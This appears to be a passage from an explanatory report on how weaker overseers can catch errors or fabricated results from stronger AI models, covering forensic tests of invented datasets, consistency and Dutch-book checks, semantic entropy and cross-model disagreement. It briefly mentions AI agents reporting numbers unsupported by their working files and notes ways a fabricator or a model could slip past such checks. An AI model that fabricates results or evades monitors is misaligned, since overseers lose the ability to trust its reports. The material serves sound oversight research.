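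A checker who tests many correlations needs a modestly stricter threshold for each. With 36 correlations, a 1% overall false positive rate and two samples of 1,000 patients, an error of about 0.16 in one correlation is enough to flag a dataset. All three datasets exceeded that. But the checker needs real patient data for comparison, and each model made only one attempt, with no feedback. A fabricator who knew the real correlations, or who started from real patient records, could avoid most of these errors.

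The mathematical limits apply to tests of the output alone, not to comparisons with something the fabricator doesn't control. As a small example, the checker needed only a calendar to spot the weekend visits in the first 12 eye-disease datasets. In an earlier blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, Wjst, a member of the same team, examined a ChatGPT dataset for an invented trial of cornea transplants. The post lists flaws such as no missing values and a surprising number of patients aged 17. Improving the dataset would not fix two other problems the post points out: such a trial would have no entry in a study registry and no backup data to show an investigator.

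Spot checks are also much better than distribution tests at catching partial fabrication. If a tenth of a trial's patients don't exist, a checker who looks up 29 random patients in hospital records has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A test of the numbers alone might need tens of thousands of records to detect the same fraud. The checker also doesn't need to know what genuine results look like. But someone has to visit the hospital or get access to its files, which is the expense Greenbaum has in mind. The records must also be ones the fabricator couldn't forge.

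An AI system's overseer may be able to do this more easily than a journal can. If a separate program records every command the system runs, a reported experiment with no matching command is suspicious whatever its numbers look like. Greenbaum likewise wants journals and funders to require computational notebooks that others can audit, instead of relying on detection after publication. This approach has limits, because most of the unsupported numbers found in the Alfaqeeh study of AI agents' working files did appear somewhere in those files.

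Fabricated data also has to pass tests invented after it was published. Brown and Heathers published the GRIM test in 2016 and used it on papers from 2011 to 2015, and Fisher examined Mendel's counts about 70 years after Mendel published them. Later checkers may also know the reference distribution better than the fabricator did. For example, the Many Labs projects measured the true size of several well-known psychological effects, which exposes anyone who invented a much larger one.

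Waiting can do serious harm, though. According to Mo and colleagues, journals take about 34 months on average to retract a paper, and sometimes more than a decade when the author is a repeat offender. They cite a study that found 1,330 retracted trials in 4,095 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the result in 8.4% of these analyses and its statistical significance in 16%. Only about 5% of affected reviews were later corrected. The threat of discovery years later may deter researchers with reputations to protect, but it doesn't help patients whose doctors have already followed the wrong advice.

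Re-examination also requires someone to keep the raw records, because future tests can detect little from a table of averages. It can't expose fabricated data that match the genuine distribution exactly, however much statistical methods improve.

Greenbaum is therefore probably right about tests of a single submitted dataset, where fabricators can improve with less effort than checkers can. The argument is weaker when the checker can demand records that someone else kept, because a fabricator who makes invented numbers look more realistic still has no patient or laboratory log to match them.

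### The frauds that nobody caught

Most of what we know about real fabrication comes from people who got caught, such as Smeesters, Fujii and Stapel. Known cases therefore make fabricators look less skilled, and tests look more effective, than they are.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose half of all fabricators are careless and half are careful. Investigators eventually expose 40% of the careless ones but only 2% of the careful ones. A researcher then tries a new test, which catches 80% of careless fabrications and 5% of careful ones:

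| Group on which the researcher tries the test | Share who are careless | Share the test catches |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricators already exposed | 95% | 76% |
| All fabricators | 50% | 43% |
| Fabricators not yet exposed | 38% | 33% |

The test looks more than twice as good on known cases as it would be on undiscovered ones. The bias is worse if similar tests caught the known frauds, because those frauds are then guaranteed to have the kind of flaw the new test checks for.

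Even crude fakes mostly seem to escape detection. Mo and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 400,000 papers from the past two decades closely resemble the products of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. The main database of retractions lists only about 55,000, and many of those papers had other problems. Resemblance doesn't prove that a paper is fake, but the gap between the two figures is large.

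Customs officials have the same difficulty. Barabesi and colleagues explain that inspectors examine only a small share of declarations, so the ones with no recorded violation include many frauds. Courts may also take so long to confirm a violation that fraudsters have since changed their methods. A program that learns from confirmed cases will therefore be good at detecting old and clumsy frauds.

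Controlled experiments avoid this bias because the experimenter knows which data are fake, including those that every test misses. But if participants have little reason to try hard, the results can understate how well skilled fabricators evade the tests. Giving the fabricator the tests, as Taloni and colleagues did, comes closer to the case that a weak overseer should worry about. We can learn little about that case from a test's results on careless fabricators. The share of failed checks fell by 86% between the first and second sets of eye-disease data, although every patient in both sets was invented.

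## Checking one model's answers for contradictions

Unlike most of the tests so far, a search for contradictions needs no reference distribution. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. A checker can see this without knowing how good Argentina's players are.

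Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The checker chooses questions whose true answers must obey some rule, whatever those answers are, and looks for cases where the model's answers break it. They tried the method on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

### Contradictions in superhuman chess

The program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, so people can't reliably judge its evaluation of a position. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Even a beginner knows that some changes shouldn't affect the rating:

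| Change that shouldn't matter | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

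Large contradictions were rare, but some exposed serious mistakes. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Fluri and colleagues searched for contradictions both at random and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger. The genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random searching.

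### Forecasts and bail decisions

For forecasting, the team asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 groups of related questions about the future. The table shows how often each model broke a rule badly, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Groups of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
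| Some quantities, such as sports records, can move in only one direction | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the bad failures on reworded questions. The team took GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule as a sign that complicated checks might keep exposing errors in much stronger models. But the score for that rule is the square root of the gap, so a gap of only 0.04 counts as a bad failure, compared with 0.2 for an event and its opposite. This lower threshold may explain part of the result.

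In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The team then made some of the criminal records clearly worse and others clearly better. In 78 cases (5%), the model first refused bail, then granted it when the suspect's record was made worse. A checker can tell that the model made an error in these cases without having a view on who deserves bail.

### Turning a contradiction into a bet

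These scores are hard to compare because each rule has its own scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts every rule on the same scale by measuring how much a bettor could earn from the contradiction.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.4. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the forecast comes true. The bettor sells the model both tickets:

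| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor receives for the two tickets | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Bettor pays on the winning ticket | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Profit | $0.10 | $0.10 |

If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent.

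A flat profit treats all gaps of 0.1 alike, though some are worse than others. The forecasts 0.5 and 0.6 overshoot 1 by 0.1, and 0.89 and 0.01 fall short by the same amount. But the second pair gives the opposite event a 1% chance when the other forecast implies 11%. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which prices move as the bettor trades. For an event with probability p and an opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

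V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This gives 0.010 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. The team counts 0.01 or more as a failure, so 0.7 and 0.4, which give 0.011, barely fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half of the question pairs.

### Does inconsistency predict error?

The team checked ten rules and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also the less accurate ones:

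| Rule | Questions from prediction sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its possible range | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability rule did very well, but it was the best of ten rules tested on a small group of forecasters, so it probably looks better than it is. Part of the correlation also arises because stronger models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam without forecasting questions, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

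The bigger limitation for an overseer is that these correlations compare one forecaster with another. They can help someone choose between two models, but they don't show that a model's contradictory forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones.

A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that an event will happen and 0.4 that it won't. The smallest repair is to lower both by 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.35. This reduces the total squared error by only 0.005 in either case, from 0.250 to 0.245 if the event happens and from 0.850 to 0.845 if it doesn't. And if the event happens, the repair has made the forecast for the event itself worse, by moving it from 0.7 to 0.65.

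This may be why making forecasts consistent has done little to improve their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a program that repaired GPT-4o-mini's forecasts using one or two rules at a time. The repaired forecasts obeyed those rules better, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several repairs on a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1 with news search. The inconsistency column covers probabilities that should add up to 1:

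| Repair | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile them without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Have a small trained model reconcile them after reading the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Both methods that removed every contradiction did worse than averaging ten forecasts. The best method used a small open model that Yuan and colleagues had trained on questions with known outcomes. When they hid GPT-5.1's reasoning from this model, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The method's success is encouraging for weak overseers, but most of the gain came from reading GPT-5.1's arguments, so persuasive but wrong reasoning could mislead the small model.

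### Asking related questions separately

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied the betting test to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5. Each model received 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and answered 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. One type of question asked for the chance that the return would fall within a certain range. A program then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from all 14 answers, per dollar staked. On this measure, the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.05, because the guaranteed profit is $0.10 and the two $1 tickets count as a $2 stake.

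The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.91. The test also works when nobody will know the outcome for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns two, five and ten years ahead and found profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

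GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when it saw all 14 questions in one prompt. An overseer should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, where the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. A system that remembers earlier sessions, or anticipates the related questions, would be harder to catch.

Irrelevant remarks had the opposite effect, and some raised the profit about tenfold. One of the most disruptive was a user's comment that their gut feeling was around 70%. Repeating a question unchanged was less useful, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

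### Measuring the spread of repeated answers

Repetition is more informative for models whose answers vary. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and if a model answers the same factual question in incompatible ways, some of the answers must be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of this variation. It has three steps:

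1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of answers in each of k groups, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ).

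Suppose we ask a model ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six answers are KRAS G12C, which is correct, and four are KRAS G12D. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. It would still be 0.67 if the six answers were wrong and the four were right, because the formula uses only the size of each group. The full method weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but counting them worked about as well.

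In 2024 tests, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A similar measure that treated every wording as a different answer scored 0.691. The tests used versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are far less capable than current models.

Results on newer models vary widely. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.88 for Qwen and Gemma models, depending on the model and the questions. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for a small model on grade-school maths problems, where it beat a measure of difficulty by a wide margin. It did similarly well on computer-generated arithmetic, but a rule that looked only at the number of digits and operations did just as well, so semantic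 entropy had apparently detected only which of those questions looked hard.

The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer every question several times. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that a score calculated from the token probabilities of a single answer does about as well. An overseer can use this score only if the model's provider reveals those probabilities.

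### Errors that come out the same every time

Semantic entropy can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues say it isn't meant to catch misconceptions learned in training, systematic reasoning errors or deliberate lies. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) write in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detectors of this kind "detect consistency, not correctness".

Even weak models repeat some errors consistently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when a small Llama 3 model hallucinated on a set of reading questions, it gave the same answer ten times out of ten in about 12% of cases.

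Stronger models may repeat their errors much more often. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had models answer questions from the US law school admission test five times each. On a test of 77 questions, leading models gave five identical answers to 92–97% of the questions, and repeated their few errors all five times. Repetition still caught some errors on a larger set of 1,037 questions, where taking GPT-5's most common answer corrected 18 wrong first answers and replaced no correct ones. Small models were unanimous on only 35–45% of questions. Agreement is also easier on a multiple-choice test than in free writing.

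More samples help only a little if a model strongly favours one wrong answer. If it gives that answer 95% of the time, five samples will all agree 77% of the time, and ten will all agree 60% of the time.

Long answers have a related problem, because one false claim can make the next look natural, as when someone invents a meeting and then consistently describes who attended. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a response with the false claims that directly followed it. In four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the follow-on claims, which were nearly four times as common.

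### What the checker has to understand

Checkers need no understanding to add up probabilities or calculate entropy, but they do need it to prepare the questions. For example, the opposite of "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" is "Will half or fewer be women?" A checker who writes "fewer than half" leaves out the case of exactly 50 women among the 100 senators, and may wrongly conclude that a consistent model contradicted itself. Avoiding this mistake takes care but no political expertise, just as the chess checks require knowing the rules but not playing well.

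Language models can write the related questions too. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write them and used another model call to reject faulty ones. Any faulty questions that remain cause a larger share of the alarms as the tested models improve. Suppose 2% of question pairs are faulty and each causes a false alarm. About one alarm in 11 is false if a model contradicts itself on 20% of the sound pairs, but two in three are false if it does so on only 1%.

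Grouping answers by meaning requires language skills but little knowledge of the subject. A reader can tell that G12C and G12D are different answers without knowing what either protein does. But correct grouping also depends on context. When a model gave both "1 October 1998" and "1998" as the launch date of a television service, the program put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged them.

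A weaker model can do this grouping. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for it, including when they checked GPT-4. *SeSE* (2025) tested a related method on Gemini 3 Flash and found that GPT-5 was not notably better than the cheaper GPT-5-mini at comparing meanings.

### Do stronger models contradict themselves less?

Stronger models are usually more consistent, but the improvement is uneven. GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on all four forecasting rules. When the chess engine Leela searched eight times as many positions, its consistency failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on simple rules, such as that bitcoin can't be more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. This rule is easy to follow if a model sees both outcomes together.

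But GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, was the most consistent of the 15 models in the stock-return test, ahead of much newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The test used each provider's default reasoning settings, which may have put some of the newer models at a disadvantage. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that in three model families, larger models were often less consistent in following certain rules, such as the rule that a broad claim must be at least as probable as a specific claim that implies it.

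Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked 350 logic questions in five versions each, for example by adding a double negative:

| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
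| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The older o4-mini did best. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 became much better at stacked negatives but also began wrongly answering "Cannot be determined" to many questions about "all" and "some". Gu and Chen require all five answers to be right, so a model that made the same mistake five times would count as inconsistent. Their scores therefore mix contradictions with ordinary errors.

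A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself on opposite or reworded questions. In one of Fluri and colleagues' experiments, telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut its bad failures on opposites from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

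It therefore matters how a model became consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a forecaster on real outcomes also reduced its contradictions, though nobody had trained it to be consistent. Consistency gained that way is some evidence of better forecasting. If developers instead train directly for consistency, as *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends, passing these checks becomes weaker evidence that the answers are right.

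## Using disagreement between models to find errors

When a model makes the same error every time it is asked a question, asking it again can't expose the error, but asking a different model might, because models from different developers don't always make the same mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models of similar size, taking two answers from each instead of ten from one. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did.

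### Measuring a second model's surprise

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) developed a method that takes less compute because the second model doesn't have to write anything. Suppose Llama 3 generates the answer that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A program runs the question and answer through a second model, Qwen2.5, and records the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. Qwen assigns "1942" a low probability, since the right year is 1941.

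The resulting score, cross-model perplexity, uses the same formula as the GPT-2 detector for invented tables, but with the checker's probabilities for the answer. If Qwen gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8, the score is 1.25; at a probability of 0.02, it is 50. The calculation doesn't use Llama's confidence, so a mistake Llama made with high confidence can score as high as one it made with low confidence. Gorbett and Jana also calculated cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain the checker's predictions were at each position, regardless of which token the answer had there.

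They tried both scores on up to 2,000 questions from each of four tests, using seven open models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. MMLU is multiple-choice, TriviaQA asks trivia questions with or without a helpful passage, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the checker was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first model:

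| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Asking the checker if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
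| Comparing with the checker's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Cross-model perplexity detected errors much better than the first model's own uncertainty on MMLU, but not on TriviaQA. Letting the checker answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked better than perplexity on all four tests, and far better on maths. Perplexity can also give a correct answer a worse score because its wording is unusual. Its main advantage is therefore that it takes little compute.

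Asking the checker outright whether the answer was right worked little better than guessing, except on maths. The small checker models' probabilities contained information that their explicit verdicts did not.

### Does the checker have to be stronger?

On MMLU, a same-sized checker from another model family did as well as a much stronger one. The best result, an AUROC of 0.896, came from Qwen 7B checking OLMo 7B. Across pairs, the correlation between AUROC and the checker's lead in accuracy was only 0.12. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on this kind of test, different training matters more than greater ability.

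But models of the same size can differ in ability. Qwen answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly, and OLMo answered 56%. When OLMo checked Mistral 7B, which was also right 56% of the time, the AUROC was 0.584, well below the 0.720 from Mistral's own entropy. The correlation of 0.12 leaves out this pair and another with nearly equal accuracy. Including them raises it to about 0.32, although 15 pairs are too few to distinguish that from zero. The results suggest that a checker can be useful without being much better than the model it checks, but they don't show that an equally good or worse checker can be useful.

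A stronger checker clearly helped on TriviaQA, where the correlation was 0.63. A checker can give a wrong answer low probability only if it has learned the right one, and models of similar ability may be missing the same facts. When Qwen (65% accuracy) checked Mistral (64%) on the version of TriviaQA with passages, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker less accurate than the model it checked, which is the case that matters most for a weak overseer.

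### The arithmetic of shared errors

Disagreement can expose an error only if the second model doesn't make it too. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 87% |
| Only the first wrong | 9% | 3% |
| Only the second wrong | 9% | 3% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 7% |
| First model's errors that disagreement exposes | 90% | 30% |
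| Error rate when the models agree | 1.2% | 7.4% |

The first model is wrong on 10% of the questions in both cases. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model answers 90% of those questions correctly, so disagreement exposes 90% of the first model's errors. If the models are both wrong on 7% of all questions, disagreement exposes only 30% of the first model's errors.

In general, if both models have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation r, the share of errors that disagreement exposes is

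(1 − e)(1 − r).

In the second column, r is 0.67. An overseer who checks only the disagreements would not notice the problem, because the first model is wrong in half of them in both columns. The extra errors are all in answers where the models agree.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement is a good reason to look more closely, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) points out. The researchers found their first unnoticed wrong translation in a migration task only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, gave a different result.

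How often disagreement means an error depends on how common errors are. In *COMED* (2026), when checkers strongly disagreed with a model's confident answer, the answer was wrong about 66% of the time on average. But in one setting, 65.5% of all answers were confident and wrong, and the share rose only to 71% among answers with strong disagreement.

### How often do models share errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

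Disagreement works somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, because two wrong models can choose different wrong answers. If the models in the table's second column chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, disagreement would expose 58% of the first model's errors instead of 30%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

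CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities the models give each option, not just their final choices.

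Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

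*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasting. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were asked about 568 events whose outcomes were already known, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

This figure exaggerates how similarly the models reason. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. If two forecasters independently pick random probabilities near 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts are uncorrelated. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the earlier research measured errors in the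 same way on equally unpredictable questions.

The models above are all old. The newest detailed measurement is in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, the judges were about 92% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, disagreement between two such judges would expose about 40% of either one's errors.

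Hossain and colleagues also express the correlation as a number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The three leading models together count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5 independent judges.

Some of the apparent correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges will all reject the same wrong label. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made a real error on 3% of the pairs. The judges would appear to be 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of 0.59, even though their real errors were independent. Nobody has shown that the key has that many mistakes, but even a few would raise the measured correlation. They could also explain part of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues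 found, since mistakes in the key make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors.

By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. But it measured how far responses departed from a standard, not whether they were wrong.

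### What agreement counts can prove

Measuring these correlations requires an answer key, which an overseer of very advanced work may not have. The overseer can still use the number of disagreements to calculate a minimum error rate. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of the two models is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 18% of the questions, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, so at least one is wrong at least 9% of the time. In the example with shared errors, they disagree on 6%, which proves only that at least one is wrong at least 3% of the time, although each is wrong 10% of the time.

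*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into an alarm. The overseer sets a standard, for example that every judge must be right more than half the time on each kind of item. A program checks whether all the judges could meet that standard under any possible answer key.

Suppose two judges each mark ten solutions as sound or faulty:

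| | Marked sound | Marked faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 1 |
| Judge B | 2 | 8 |

Judge B marked only two of the ten solutions as sound. If B recognized more than half of the sound solutions, there are at most three of them. Judge A marked only one solution as faulty, so if A caught more than half of the faulty solutions, there is at most one, and at least nine are sound. These limits contradict each other, so at least one judge falls short of the standard. The overseer learns this without reading any of the solutions, but can't tell which judge is at fault, because A's marks could all be correct if nine solutions are sound, and B's could all be correct if two are.

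*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives an example in which two graders judge 25 comparisons between two chatbots' replies. For each comparison, a grader decides that the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. One grader gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. The paper considers all 351 ways the correct verdicts could be divided among the three kinds. In every case, at least one grader must have been no more than about 46% accurate on at least one kind. Judged against human votes, one grader was only 14% accurate on ties, so the check correctly detected a problem but greatly understated it.

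The alarm never gives a false positive, provided that each item has a correct answer. Comparing verdicts item by item can catch failures that comparing totals misses, since two judges might give each verdict the same number of times but disagree on every item. No version of the alarm can detect an error that all the judges share, because unanimous judges could all be right.

### Keeping checkers different

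A checker from a different company can still share a model's errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one sold by Google and one by Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The companies have announced no connection between the two models.

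A slightly altered copy of the same model is a poor checker too. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a small model with a version that stored its numbers less precisely. Disagreement between the two was about as good a sign of error as the original model's entropy, which takes no extra computation to obtain. Changing the order of the answer options was more informative.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose checkers without an answer key. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare the responses. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

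(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in each response and measured the distances again, to remove the part due only to how often each character appears. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the most distant pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the closest pairs (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in meaning between the responses did not help predict this agreement. The correlation between distance and excess agreement was modest, at −0.22 after controlling for ability and meaning, and they didn't test whether choosing distant models catches more errors.

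Giving checkers different methods may work better. *Theoria* (2026) compared three checkers, a system that checks each step of an argument and two judges that assess the whole argument at once. At least one of the three made a mistake on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. An overseer would still have to work out which checker to believe on the other 13.

### Is a weak model's ignorance useful?

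Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones, with an average correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time when choosing between two responses, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that knew the answer to 32% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would be just as accurate. Its errors from guessing would be uncorrelated with any other model's but would give the overseer no information, so a low correlation alone doesn't make a small model a good checker.

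If we take the measured rates at face value, we can compare two possible checkers for a leading model that is wrong 8% of the time:

| | Another leading model | Small open model |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's accuracy | 92% | 66% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Leading model's errors exposed | 40% | 55% |
| Its correct answers wrongly flagged | 4% | 33% |
| Flags that are right | 50% | 13% |

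The small model exposes more errors, but only because it disagrees with the leading model so often. About one in eight of those disagreements marks a real error, compared with one in 12 or 13 answers picked at random.

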